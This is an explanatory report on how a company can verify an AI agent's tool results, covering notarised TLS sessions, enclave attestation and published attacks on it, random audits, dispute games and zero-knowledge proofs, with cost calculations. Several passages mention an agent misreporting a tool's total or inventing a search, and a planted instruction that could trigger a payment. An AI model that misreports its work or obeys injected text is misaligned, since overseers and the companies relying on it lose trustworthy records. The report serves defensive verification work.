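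### Why an ordinary web session convinces nobody else

The agent's runtime reaches the refund tool over HTTPS, which protects web traffic with the TLS protocol. Each session begins with a handshake, in which the server shows a certificate, signs part of the exchange and agrees on secret session keys with the client. As Lin and colleagues outline, these keys encrypt and authenticate the data. The runtime can therefore be sure that the figure 4,120 came from the hosting firm's server and that nobody changed it on the way.

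The vendor, who controls the runtime, can't pass this certainty on to the company. Both ends of the connection hold the session keys, so anyone who can check the data can also forge them, as with a record that carries a MAC. After the session, the vendor could encrypt 4,210 with the same keys, and the result would look just like a message from the server. The server's signature doesn't help because it covers only the handshake.

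A zero-knowledge proof made by the vendor alone, acting as the client, would not help either. In the zkTLS extension that Lin and colleagues describe, the client records the session, then proves that the handshake was valid and that certain data appeared in the response. But a client that holds the session keys can fabricate a response and validly prove that the data appear in it. To prevent this, someone else has to make the record unchangeable before the client has the complete keys.

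### How a notary joins the session

TLSNotary, the software that Grigor and colleagues use in VET, gives this task to a notary. The client and the notary jointly run the client's side of the TLS session, each with only a share of the session keys. For example, if the key were the number 7,305, the client might hold 2,918 and the notary 4,387. The shares add up to the key (modulo 10,000), but neither share alone reveals anything about it. The two parties use multi-party computation, which lets them calculate with their secret numbers without revealing them to each other.

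A notarised refund query goes roughly like this:

1. The runtime connects to the hosting firm's server and completes the handshake jointly with the notary. To the server, this looks like any other client.
2. The runtime and the notary jointly encrypt the query, which the notary never sees in readable form.
3. The encrypted response arrives, and the runtime commits to it before it can forge a different one.
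4. The runtime learns the content of the response, and the notary signs a commitment to the whole transcript.
5. Later, the runtime opens the parts of the transcript that the auditor needs.

The notary doesn't learn the contents, or even which server the runtime contacted. The auditor sees only the parts the vendor discloses, so the vendor can hide its access key for the refund tool.

But partial disclosure can mislead. A vendor could reveal a total of 4,120 and hide the field showing that the total was for February. VET reduces this risk by using hashes to specify in advance the functions that build each request and read each response. The auditor then checks that the disclosed text is consistent with those functions. For the refund tool, the rules should require the vendor to disclose the month.

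A notarised session supports the exchange claim, as a receipt signed by the server would. If the faulty tool sends 4,210, the notary certifies 4,210. The hosting firm doesn't have to do anything, but the notary has to take part during the call, so it can't notarise past queries.

The company also has to trust the notary. A vendor that ran the notary, or colluded with it, would control both key shares and could forge any response. The company or its auditor should therefore choose the notary. Grigor and colleagues suggest dividing the role among several organisations or running the notary on trusted hardware. In their test, trusted hardware made a 32-message session about 12% slower.

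VET's proofs don't protect against replay, so a vendor could present an old proof again. Grigor and colleagues propose adding timestamps or public random values. If the refund tool accepts an extra field, the manager could also put a nonce in the query, which the notary would certify along with the response. Even then, the vendor could send the same query several times and show only the answer it preferred.

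### What notarisation costs

Grigor and colleagues timed calls to five language models, with a 500-byte request and a one-kilobyte response. They compared direct calls, notarised calls and calls through a proxy, a relay program that runs on trusted hardware and certifies what it forwards.

| Model | Direct call | Proxy on trusted hardware | Notarised, 1st message | Notarised, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
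| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s |
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s |
| Ministral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s | 1.59 s | 6.03 s |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |

They summarise the overhead as typically below three times the direct call. This holds for first messages, but by the 32nd message four of the five models exceed it, and Ministral 3B takes almost eight times as long as a direct call. The direct times are for a single message, so the later ratios may be slightly too high. The ratios differ between models mainly because some answer faster than others. Notarisation adds 0.6 to 1.1 seconds to the first message and 4.3 to 5.2 seconds to the 32nd.

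Later messages take longer because each request to a language model contains the whole conversation so far, and the notary's work grows with the number of bytes. A refund query is a single short request, so the first-message figures are a better guide to its delay. If the database normally answers in five milliseconds, notarisation would make the query over a hundred times slower, but the manager would wait only about a second.

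Setting up a session also takes time. When Grigor and colleagues used one long session for a whole conversation, setup took 9.8 seconds for six messages, the most the notary could handle. They then opened a new short session for each message while the previous one was still running, which cut the setup time to about 1.5 seconds and allowed 32 messages.

Data size is a stricter limit. The public notary in the test accepted 4 kilobytes sent and 16 received per session, and the testers' own notaries accepted 64 kilobytes each way. These limits are plenty for a single total, but not for a query that returns thousands of rows.

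### Combining proofs for a whole agent

Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent called VeriTrade to show that one agent can use several kinds of proof. VeriTrade fetches market prices and the odds on a prediction market, asks Claude Haiku 4.5 for a decision, and places the trade on an exchange. The proxy on trusted hardware certifies the market data. The proxy can read everything it forwards, which doesn't matter for public prices. The calls to Claude contain an access key and perhaps a private prompt, so VeriTrade notarises them instead. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average with notarisation and 4.2 seconds in a comparison run with the proxy.

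Anyone can check a trade against the agent's identity document, which lists the model, the tools and the method of proof for each. The agent's identifier is the hash of this document, so the host can't swap in another model without changing the identifier.

VET's composition theorem describes what the combined record guarantees. Each proof system is sound against a certain class of attackers. For example, a notarised session is sound against attackers who control neither the notary nor the server. The theorem states that the combined proof is sound against

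Adv_agent = Adv_core ∩ Adv_tool 1 ∩ Adv_tool 2 ∩ …

where "core" refers to the language model and ∩ means that an attacker must belong to all the classes. To see why, consider what the verifier checks: every component proof is valid, and each tool's result reappears unchanged in the model's next input. If the verifier still accepts a false record, at least one component proof must be a forgery, and the soundness of that component rules this out.

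An attacker outside any one of these classes may therefore be able to defeat the whole proof. For example, someone who can break the hardware behind VeriTrade's proxy can change the trade by supplying a false price, without corrupting the notary. A person relying on VeriTrade has to trust the notary, the model's provider, both sources of market data, and the maker and physical keeper of the proxy's hardware. If five such assumptions each had an independent 2% chance of being false, the chance that at least one was false would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%.

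The theorem covers only the outputs that the host discloses. VeriTrade's host could ask Claude for ten decisions and submit the one it liked best, with a valid proof.

### How trusted hardware identifies a program

A notary can't tell whether the refund tool added the rows correctly, because it doesn't know which program ran on the server. Trusted hardware can identify that program. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that with such hardware, one party runs the chip and another secures it. Here the hosting firm would run the chip, and a manufacturer such as Intel or AMD would secure it.

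When the refund program starts, the processor hashes the code it loads to produce the launch measurement. The program generates a pair of signing keys in isolated memory, where the hosting firm shouldn't be able to read the private key. It then requests an attestation from the processor, which is a signed report containing the launch measurement and a hash of the new public key. The manufacturer's certificates authenticate the key that signs the report.

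The auditor checks the certificates and the signature, compiles the published source code herself, and compares the compiled program's hash with the launch measurement. If they match, she knows that the private key belongs to that program. She can accept any receipt signed with this key as the program's own output, so one attestation can cover thousands of receipts. If the program is correct, it won't sign a total of 4,210 for rows that add up to 4,120.

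The hosting firm still supplies the rows, so the program should check them against a commitment published earlier, as with a computation proof. The auditor also has to know what the program does. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that a company with secret code can show that particular code ran, but that this alone doesn't show the code is trustworthy. It suggests letting a language model inspect the code on trusted hardware and sign a verdict.

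*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an auditor of this kind, which reads private files and answers questions about them without releasing the files. Its reliability depends on the language model it uses. A small model can run entirely on the trusted hardware, but a stronger one may have to run elsewhere, which means sending requests about the private files to an outside provider.

The main advantage of trusted hardware is speed. Grigor and colleagues estimate that programs take between 1 and 1.3 times as long on it as on an ordinary machine. Computation proofs for language models take dozens of times as long as running the model without a proof.

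A client also has to check that it is connected to the machine that produced the attestation. *Transparent Attested DNS for Confidential Computing Services* (2025) describes how a malicious service owner with a valid web certificate could intercept data between the client and the trusted hardware. The usual defence is to tie the attestation to the TLS session, but SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar tested seven ways of doing this and none prevented such redirection. The flaw affected Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp, among other systems. The flaw threatens the secrecy of a query more than the refund total, because the auditor can check the program's signature on the total.

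### Physical and software attacks

Trusted hardware encrypts a program's memory so that the machine's owner can't read it. Server processors lack some safeguards that earlier chips had, because removing them made it possible to protect much larger memories. Researchers have exploited their absence with interposers, small circuit boards that sit between the processor and a memory module.

TEE.fail, disclosed in October 2025, exploits these processors' deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always give the same encrypted value. An observer who can't decrypt a value can still recognise it when it reappears. A signing program typically fills a small table with precomputed numbers, then looks up entries in an order that depends on the private key. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, recorded the encrypted entries as the program filled the table and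 recognised each one as the program read it back, which let them recover an Intel attestation key from a single signature.

With a key from one fully updated machine, they could sign attestations for any program on any computer, even if the program ran without protection. They also passed off an attestation from someone else's Nvidia hardware as their own. A hosting firm that did the same could sign a total of 4,210 under an attestation for the correct refund program.

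The DDRop attack, disclosed in September 2026, drops some writes to memory instead of reading its contents (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, *DDRop*, 2026). The old data stay in place, and the processor can tell that they are properly encrypted but not that they are out of date. On Intel's TDX, the attacker uses this to reach the record holding the launch measurement of their own virtual machine and replace it with the measurement of a trusted program. The processor's software then issues a valid attestation containing the false measurement. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), this is the first interposer attack to alter the contents of DDR5 memory, the current server standard. Battering RAM, an earlier attack from KU Leuven, worked only on the older DDR4.

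Two other attacks from 2026 need no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with Fabricked* describes how a malicious cloud host can misdirect memory traffic while an AMD server starts up, and then forge attestations every time. XCA's *Mior* (2026) presents a later attack of the same family, which redirects the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls, so the processor's checks succeed even though the memory protections are not in place.

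| Attack | Disclosed | What the attacker needs | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Physical access to a DDR4 server | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical access to a DDR5 server | Under $1,000 |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | Control of an AMD host's software | None |
| Mior | September 2026 | Control of an AMD host's software | None |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Brief physical access and control of the host's software | $159 in parts |

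AMD and Intel both responded to TEE.fail by saying that physical attacks were never within the scope of their protections (AMD, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025; Intel, *TEE.fail*, 2025). AMD plans no mitigations. In a separate statement on Battering RAM and a related attack, Intel (2025) advises those who rely on attestations to understand how the machines are physically protected. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no microcode update can change the memory encryption in existing processors.

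This position is reasonable if the attacker is a stranger on the internet. It does little to help a company that distrusts its hosting firm, because a firm that owns the server can open it at any time. The company is better protected if the hosting firm rents machines from a large cloud provider, since the firm then has no physical access and doesn't control the host's software, but the company has to trust the provider not to help the firm cheat. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check that a processor is in a secure data centre, or accept only particular processors on an approved list.

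### Rechecking a random share of calls

If the auditor is allowed to see the data, she can run some of the calls again. The hosting firm commits to every query, table and result at the time of the call, for instance by publishing one Merkle root each evening. The auditor later picks calls at random, asks for their data, checks the data against the commitment and repeats the computation.

Suppose the refund tool answers 1,000 queries in a month, 50 of them wrongly, and the auditor checks each query with a probability of 5%. She misses any given error with probability 0.95, so she catches at least one of the 50 with probability

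1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

She does about a twentieth of the work of a full check and has a 92% chance of discovering that the tool is unreliable. But if only one answer is wrong, her chance of finding it is 5%.

Sampling is therefore better at catching persistent faults and habitual cheating than a single large fraud. A fine can deter a single fraud, but it has to be high. A firm that gains g from one false answer keeps it with probability 0.95, and loses it and pays a fine F with probability 0.05, so cheating loses money on average only if F is more than 19 times g. For a false answer worth 100,000, the fine must exceed 1.9 million, and the auditor must be able to collect it.

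The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the number of calls. *IMMACULATE* (2026), which applies random audits to language models, gives the formula

N = log η / log(1 − αd)

where α is the share of false answers, d is the chance that a check recognises a false answer, and η is the acceptable risk of missing all of them. If 10% of answers are false and every check is reliable, 29 checks are enough to catch at least one with 95% probability, whether the service answered a thousand queries or a billion. If a check recognises only 1% of false answers, the auditor needs about 3,000. Refund totals are easy to check, so they belong near the first case. A language model's output may be nearer the second, because harmless rounding differences can hide small deviations.

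The firm must not know which calls the auditor will pick until it has committed to all of them, or it could answer only those correctly. In *VeriLLM* (2025), a scheme for checking language models run on other people's machines, the random choice comes from values computed after everyone has posted their commitments. The machines also cannot distinguish test requests from real ones.

Re-execution works only if the same input always gives the same output. Adding up saved rows meets this condition. A query for refunds "in the last 30 days" meets it only if the record includes the date the tool ran the query. The firm also has to save the seed for any random numbers a program uses, and keep the old version of the tool if a software update changes how it rounds.

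The firm also has to keep the data as they were at the time of the call. Suppose the tool correctly returned 4,120 and a clerk later entered another March refund of 300. An auditor who ran the query on the current table would get 4,420 and might wrongly accuse the firm of cheating. The firm needn't copy the whole database every evening if it keeps a dated log of changes from which it can rebuild any earlier version. The auditor should count missing data as a failed check, because otherwise the firm could hide wrong results by deleting the data needed to check them.

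The auditor can't repeat calls to live sources such as web searches and share prices. A notarised session can preserve what the source sent, and the auditor can then repeat any calculation based on it.

Some systems run every call on several independent machines and accept the majority's answer. This catches a single error immediately, but each extra machine must repeat the whole call, and the result is reliable only if most of the machines are honest.

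### Narrowing a dispute to one step

If the auditor repeats a query and gets a different total, the company needs a way to settle who is right. A dispute game lets a referee do this by checking just one step of the computation instead of running the whole program a third time, which might take hours if the computation is long.

Suppose the firm claims 4,210 and the auditor gets 4,120. Both start from 0, record the running total after each of the four rows and commit to these records. The referee asks each of them for the running total after two rows, and both give 2,150, so the disagreement must come from the last two rows. Both give 3,620 after the third row, which leaves only the last addition. The referee asks for the fourth row, checks it against the committed table and computes 3,620 + 500 = 4,120, so the auditor wins.

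If the firm had claimed 2,240 after two rows instead, the referee would have searched the first half. Each question halves the range, so a program with a million steps takes about 20 questions. For a real program, each side commits to a hash of the entire memory after each step, and the referee sees only the few values that the disputed step uses. A side that doesn't answer in time loses, because otherwise the firm could avoid defeat by staying silent.

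Blockchain projects use such games to accept results provisionally, a method known as optimistic verification. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the resulting fraud proofs, with their challenge periods, alongside cryptographic proofs and hardware attestations. When nobody objects, the only substantial work is running the program once. But the method works only if at least one honest party has the data, a reason to check them and enough time to object. A longer challenge period gives that party a better chance to object but delays the final answer. A manager who needs the refund total today may have to act before the period ends, and a later ruling can't reverse a payment the bank has already sent.

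### Proving only the challenged calls

The auditor can't repeat a query if the company doesn't want her to see individual refunds. The company can instead commit to every call and produce a zero-knowledge proof only for calls that someone challenges. It then has to produce few proofs, and the auditor gets the same assurance about a challenged call as if the company had proved it immediately.

Proving only a random selection of replies saves a lot of computation for language models. Even at FlashProve's overhead, a provider that proved one reply in a thousand would add less than 10% to its computing bill. *IMMACULATE* combines random selection with computation proofs for this reason.

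At the time of the call, the firm has to save what it would need to answer a later challenge: the original input, the exact version of the program and a commitment that its proof system can use. If the firm later can't prove a result, the auditor can't tell an honest archiving mistake from fraud. Under the contract, a missing proof should therefore count as a wrong answer. The contract should also limit the number of challenges so that a competitor can't ruin the firm with thousands of them.

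### Results that are easy to check

For some tools, the output contains enough information for the verifier to check it quickly. Suppose the company asks for its refunds in ascending order and gets 500, 950, 1,200 and 1,470. The auditor can check the order by comparing each number with the next. Sorting a million refunds takes about 20 million comparisons, while checking the order takes just under one million.

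She also has to check that the list contains the right refunds. A tool that returned 500 four times would pass the comparison test, because those numbers are in order too. The tool can give each refund's row number in the original table, so that she can confirm every row appears exactly once.

A mathematical proof written for a proof assistant such as Lean is a more striking example. An AI agent may search for weeks and try thousands of approaches, but the verifier needs to check only the finished proof. The check doesn't depend on which model found the proof or whether the agent's log is accurate. The verifier still has to trust the checking program and read the theorem to confirm that it is the one she asked for.

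Random tests can help where a full check would take too long. To check a claimed product of two tables with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a verifier can multiply both sides by the same random column of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong product passes each test at most half the time, so the chance that it passes 20 independent tests is below one in a million. The 20 tests take about 60 million steps, while multiplying the tables the usual way takes about a billion.

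Claims that something doesn't exist are usually harder to check, but a sorted list can help. If the firm commits to a list of refunds sorted by customer number, it can show that customer 3,050 received no refund by opening the neighbouring entries for customers 3,041 and 3,077. The verifier needs separate evidence that the whole list is sorted, because otherwise customer 3,050 could appear elsewhere in it.

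The refund total has no comparable shortcut, since checking it directly means adding up the rows again.

### Getting trustworthy data about the physical world

None of these methods would detect the error if the clerk typed 1,470 for a refund of 1,740. A notary would certify the resulting total of 4,120, attested hardware would compute it correctly, and an auditor who repeated the query would get the same number. To detect the error, the auditor needs data from a source that doesn't depend on the clerk.

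Kleppmann (2026), in *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)*, describes a research project on this problem, with £2.4 million from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Kleppmann accepts that cryptography only relates one number to another. The project aims to address this limit by collecting authenticated data from many sources and proving what follows from that data.

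One of Kleppmann's examples is a steel company that says it makes steel with low carbon emissions. Nobody can confirm this from a sample of the metal, because it doesn't show how the company's electricity or hydrogen was produced. But TLSNotary could certify the company's list of bank transactions, and the company could match each payment with an invoice. A zero-knowledge proof could then show that the company bought a lot of renewable electricity and green hydrogen and no coke, without revealing its suppliers or prices. The company would also have to show that it wasn't reselling steel from someone else's blast furnace.

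Signed sensor readings, authenticated emails and inspectors' certificates could all feed into such a proof. Each source can still mislead, for example if a sensor signs an accurate reading of the wrong pipe or an inspector takes a bribe. Kleppmann and a student have described how a data centre could prove each customer's share of its carbon emissions. For supply chains in general, the approach is still a hypothesis. The centre plans to use prototype agents to test whether such proofs help parties who distrust each other reach agreement.

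The same method would work for the refunds. A notarised session with the company's bank would show a payment of 1,740 where the database has 1,470, and a proof could compare the two totals without revealing any customer's name. The auditor would rely on the bank and the notary instead of the clerk. She still would not know whether the customer had returned the goods, or whether the company had paid other refunds from an account it hadn't mentioned.

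## When the costlier proof is justified

Basu argues that interactive agents, which answer while the user waits, should not use zero-knowledge proofs because the proofs take too long to generate, they need special hardware, and a model that ran exactly as specified can still produce false output. Each of these objections applies to only some tool calls.

### Basu's three objections

Basu wrote in March 2026 that zkAgent takes minutes per query and that zkLLM is thousands of times slower than running the model without a proof. The overhead for language models has since fallen to roughly 40 to 95 times, but proving a long reply from a capable model still takes a minute or more. That is too slow for an assistant that has to prove its whole reply before showing it. Proving is fast enough for a small computation by a tool, since a purpose-built circuit could probably prove a refund total in well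 under a second.

The proof can also arrive after the answer. American Express' *Trust Without Disclosure* (2026) recommends proofs for work that can wait, such as checking credentials in advance or preparing a batch of audits. An agent can make proofs between messages while negotiating a contract, but not while trading within milliseconds.

The hardware objection concerns the prover. Verifying a proof takes far less computing power than making one, so a phone can check a proof that a data centre took minutes to make. If the model and tools run on the user's phone, the user has no outside operator to distrust and rarely needs a proof. The objection matters most for a small tool operator without a graphics processor, who would have to rent one and include the rent in the price of each call.

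Basu considers the third objection the most important. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation ran correctly, but a language model can correctly compute a false sentence. Basu's comparison table therefore lists receipts as catching hallucinations and proofs as missing them. But the proofs in the table cover only the model's inference. They show that a particular model wrote "refunds in March came to 4,120", whereas Basu's system, NabaOS, checks whether that sentence agrees with the tool's output. The table compares methods that verify different things, and it has no column for proofs that the tool computed its output correctly.

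If the faulty refund tool returns 4,210 and the agent repeats that figure, NabaOS would approve the reply, and a proof of the model's inference would also be valid. Only a proof of the tool's computation would expose the error. Basu excludes this case by placing compromised tools outside the threat model.

Basu's point about false reports still holds, because the agent can misreport the tool's total even when the proof of that total is valid. The company therefore needs a report checker whether or not it buys proofs. In Basu's benchmark, replies that NabaOS rated "Fully Verified" were correct 98.7% of the time, and most of the remaining errors came from the tool's output. Because the tools were simulated, the benchmark doesn't measure how often real tools err, but it does show which errors remain after a reply passes the report check.

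zkAgent, by Wang and colleagues, covers part of the gap because it proves the tool results as well as the model's run. The model could still claim in its final answer to have run a search that appears nowhere in the proved transcript, which a report checker could catch by comparing the two. Basu accepts that proofs and receipts can work together.

For autonomous agents whose tool calls the runtime can't observe, Basu suggests repeating deterministic computations and comparing the results. Like a proof, this tests whether a tool computed correctly, but it usually takes much less computation, so a proof is worth considering only where repetition isn't a good option.

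### Conditions a proof cannot do without

A proof reduces risk only if the tool might otherwise return a wrong result. The usual reason to expect a wrong result is that the operator gains from it. For example, a hosting firm that earns a percentage of the refunds it processes would profit from a higher total. Honest mistakes are a weaker reason to require a proof. If the agreed program has a bug, the firm can still produce a valid proof of the buggy result, so the proof prevents only mistakes in running the program, such as using last month's version. The company using the tool can find many of those mistakes with a few test queries.

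The verifier must also be unable to repeat the call with less effort. Privacy is the best reason for this. An auditor who may not see customers' refunds can't add them up, and a loan applicant can't run a lender's secret model. In both cases, the proof must be zero-knowledge.

A high running cost is a weaker reason to use a proof, because the proof costs even more than the run. Suppose a simulation costs $1 to run and $100 to run with a proof. A single verifier who has the data should repeat it for $1. The proof is the better choice when more than about a hundred verifiers would otherwise each repeat the run, or when the verifier can't access suitable machines.

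The two sides have to agree on a deterministic program, since otherwise they have no exact statement to prove. The program can use random numbers if the operator commits to the seed in advance. It can also be secret, but then someone the verifier trusts has to inspect it and confirm that it matches the commitment.

The inputs also need authentication, for instance through an early commitment to the table or a bank's signature on each row. Otherwise, the hosting firm can falsify the rows instead of the total. A company with neither a commitment nor signatures should usually pay for better evidence about the rows before paying for a proof.

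Finally, the proof has to arrive before the decision that depends on it. A proof that takes two minutes is acceptable for a payment sent at the end of the day, but useless for a trade that has to happen immediately.

### Conditions that add weight

A proof is more valuable when the action that follows is automatic or irreversible. Gabbay contrasts certificates, which the receiving system checks before it acts, with signatures, which show where a message came from, and logs, which help people reconstruct events afterwards. A company can later correct a wrong refund total in a report, but if software immediately sends the money and the recipient empties the account, a signed receipt may identify the culprit without recovering the money.

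Irreversibility is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify a proof. A proof can still be justified when a person reviews the decision and can reverse it. An irreversible payment based on unauthenticated rows remains unsafe even if a proof shows that the rows were added correctly.

A proof is easier to justify when many verifiers share its cost. If 500 franchise owners rely on the same total, a ten-cent proof costs each of them 0.02 cents. A single verifier may still have good reason to buy a proof if the data are private and the possible loss is large.

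### A break-even rule

The decision can be written as an inequality. Let p₀ be the chance of accepting a wrong result with the best cheaper evidence, p₁ the chance with a proof, L the loss from accepting a wrong result, and C the extra cost of the proof. On average, the proof pays for itself if

(p₀ − p₁) · L > C

Suppose a tool call costs $0.001 and the same call with a proof costs 100 times as much, or $0.10. The extra cost is $0.099. If the proof lowers the chance of accepting a wrong result by 1 in 10,000, the break-even loss is

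L = $0.099 / 0.0001 = $990

The proof is worth buying when a wrong answer would cost the company more than $990. The hundredfold increase in price adds less than ten cents, which is little compared with a large payment.

The drop in probability should include only errors that the proof would prevent. If one result in 1,000 is wrong and nine out of ten of those errors come from mistyped rows, a perfect proof of the addition lowers the risk of a wrong result by only 1 in 10,000. Flaws in the proof system reduce the benefit further, because p₁ is never quite zero.

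The extra cost should include all the company's spending on the proof, such as development, a security audit and verification. The table shows how changing one part of the example affects the break-even loss.

| Change to the example | Average extra cost per call | Drop in risk | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.099 | 1 in 10,000 | $990 |
| A call with a proof costs 10 times as much, not 100 | $0.009 | 1 in 10,000 | $90 |
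| Development costs $50,000, spread over a million calls | $0.149 | 1 in 10,000 | $1,490 |
| Development costs $50,000, spread over 10,000 calls | $5.099 | 1 in 10,000 | $50,990 |
| The firm proves a random 1% of calls, with no deterrent effect | $0.00099 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $990 |
| The firm proves a random 1% of calls, and this deters half of the wrong results | $0.00099 | About 1 in 20,000 | About $20 |
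| The company recovers 90% of any loss | $0.099 | 1 in 10,000 | $9,900 |

Sampling lowers the cost and the direct benefit by the same factor, so without deterrence the break-even loss stays at $990. Sampling is good value when it deters the firm from cheating. As with random rechecks, deterrence requires early commitments and a large fine. For a 1% sample, the fine must be more than 99 times what the firm gains from a false answer. A smaller fine may be enough if the firm also fears losing its customers.

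Legal recourse, by contrast, raises the break-even loss. If the company can recover 90% of a loss, only the remaining 10% counts, so L has to be ten times as large to justify the proof. But the company can recover money only for errors it discovers. If it discovers half of them and recovers 90% of those losses, its average recovery is 45%, and the break-even loss is $990 / 0.55 = $1,800. Legal fees and the risk that the firm goes bankrupt would bring this closer to $990. The prospect of a lawsuit may also discourage cheating, which lowers p₀ and makes a proof less valuable.

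The probabilities are the hardest part to estimate. An average over past calls can mislead, because a dishonest operator may answer thousands of small queries correctly and cheat on the one that moves a million dollars. The company should estimate the risk separately for calls of different value. It can also start from a known loss and calculate the drop in risk that would justify the proof. For a loss of $50,000 and an extra cost of $0.099, that drop is about 1 in 500,000. The manager can judge whether cheating is at least that likely, which is easier than estimating an exact probability.

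### A personal assistant's email search

A user asks an assistant whether Alice has written about a deadline. The assistant searches the mailbox and says that she sent three messages.

The email provider gains almost nothing by hiding one of Alice's messages, and the user can open the mailbox to check. The provider may also change its search method at any time without publishing it, which leaves no agreed program for a proof to check. If a missed message typically costs the user $5 worth of time, spending an extra ten cents on the proof would be justified only if it lowered the risk of a miss by about 2 percentage points. Fraud or faults in the provider's search are unlikely to be that common.

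The larger risk is that the model miscounts the messages, invents a search or misunderstands what Alice wrote. A runtime log and a report checker deal with the first two problems, and a link to each message lets the user judge whether the model understood Alice. The log doesn't need a signature if the user controls the runtime and nobody else has to rely on the log.

A computation proof isn't worth buying here, so Basu's preference for cheaper evidence is sound in this case.

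### A lender's score from a secret model

A lender's agent sends an applicant's income and debts to a scoring tool, which uses a model that the lender keeps secret. The score is low and the lender refuses the loan. The applicant wants to know whether the lender used the same approved model for her as for everyone else.

A loan applicant can't repeat the lender's calculation without the model, and the lender might gain from using a harsher model for certain neighbourhoods. The lender can commit to one version of the model and fix its rounding rules, so that the same data always give the same score. The applicant can check her own data, and her bank can sign the income figures. A loan decision can also usually wait a few minutes. All the necessary conditions can therefore be met.

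If a wrongful refusal costs a loan applicant $2,000 and a proof adds ten cents, the proof is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of a wrongful refusal by at least 1 in 20,000. Many credit-scoring models are much smaller than language models, so ten cents may cover the proof. The lender would pay for the proof but the applicant would bear the loss, so a lender may decline to buy it even when its total benefit exceeds its cost. A regulator or a contract might have to require it.

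A zero-knowledge proof is justified if applicants need evidence they can check themselves. An independent inspector should first examine the committed model, because the proof shows only that the lender applied it consistently. The lender could still produce valid proofs for a model that discriminates against everyone in one district. If the only verifier is a regulator with access to the model and the applications, the regulator should instead rerun the model on a random sample of applications, which gives good evidence of routine cheating with less computation.

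### A payment released on a database result

A manufacturer has agreed to reimburse a retailer for refunds on faulty goods. At the end of March, the manufacturer's agent queries the retailer's database for the total, and software immediately pays it. The correct total is $4.12 million, but the tool returns $4.21 million.

The retailer gains $90,000 from the error. The manufacturer can't add up the refunds itself because the retailer may not disclose its customers' purchases. The program is simple, both sides can agree on it, and the payment can wait a few seconds. Even if development and auditing raise the extra cost to about $5 per query, the proof pays for itself if it lowers the risk of such an error by roughly 1 in 18,000.

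The manufacturer should buy the proof, provided the rows are authenticated. For example, the retailer's payment processor could sign each refund, and the retailer could commit to the full list every evening. Signatures won't show whether a refund was for faulty goods, so the manufacturer may still need to inspect some returned items.

The payment software should check the proof itself. If it relied on the language model for the result, a hallucination or a planted instruction could release the money. The software should also copy the amount directly from the proved output, so that the model can't change 4.12 to 4.21.

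If the manufacturer can hold the payment for 30 days or deduct an overpayment from the next month's bill, a receipt and occasional audits may be enough instead, because the manufacturer could recover most of the loss. It could also accept receipts for small payments and require proofs above a threshold. The threshold should apply to the running total, since otherwise the retailer could split a large claim into many small ones.

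### Why a proof usually still needs a receipt

A proof that the total is 4,120 is equally valid whoever sends it. Unless the proven statement includes further information, the proof doesn't show who returned the total, the time of the query or the request that led to it. These facts matter in a dispute. If the manufacturer claims that the retailer answered its query with another month's total, a valid proof of that total doesn't settle whether the retailer sent it in reply.

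Gabbay's proposed certificate for agents' actions has the same need. It has no separate field for the sender or the time. A designer could add both to the certificate's public data, but a prover could write any name or time there. A signature would tie the certificate to a key holder, and an outside timestamp would support the stated time. Gabbay therefore proposes using certificates in addition to signing and logging.

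The retailer can combine a receipt and a proof in four steps:

1. The tool answers the query, and its server immediately signs a receipt. This contains the manufacturer's nonce, the time, commitments to the query and the total, the commitment to the table, and the program's identifier.
2. The server generates the proof. The statement includes the same commitments and shows that the committed total results from running the program on the committed query and table.
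3. The server signs a short second record containing the hash of the receipt and the hash of the proof.
4. The payment software checks both signatures, the proof and the match between their commitments before it releases the money.

The second step prevents the retailer from attaching a genuine proof to the wrong receipt. If the receipt uses salted hashes, the proved program must compute those hashes too, or the retailer must open them for the manufacturer. Two short hashes add little computation to the proof.

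Signing the first receipt immediately also prevents the retailer from changing its answer while it generates the proof. The contract can set a deadline for the proof, after which the manufacturer treats the result as unproved. The receipt adds less than a millisecond of computing to a proof that may take seconds or minutes, so cost is rarely a reason to omit it.

Some proofs don't need a receipt. A mathematician who wants to know whether a theorem is true doesn't need to know which server found the proof or when. A blockchain may already record the sender and the order of submissions. A verifier who puts a fresh nonce in the statement and receives the proof over a secure connection knows enough to act immediately, but may have trouble convincing someone else later.

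### What the EU AI Act requires

Some companies present signed logs as legally required. EmpowerID's *Your AI Agent Audit Trail Is Probably Just a Log File* (2026) claims that structured logs don't satisfy the EU AI Act's record-keeping requirements but cryptographic receipts do. Pico (2026), in *EU AI Act Article 12*, calls tamper-evident logging "mandatory". The Bot Club, in *EU AI Act Article 12*, claims it is mandatory for every decision by a high-risk system.

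Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't require computation proofs, and it doesn't mention signatures, hashes or tamper-evidence. It requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on the market, and monitor its operation. Remote biometric identification systems must also log certain details, such as the start and end of each use.

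EmpowerID's other references are also flawed. It cites Article 53, which concerns general-purpose models, and describes Annex IV as a record-keeping requirement, although Annex IV lists what a system's technical documentation must contain.

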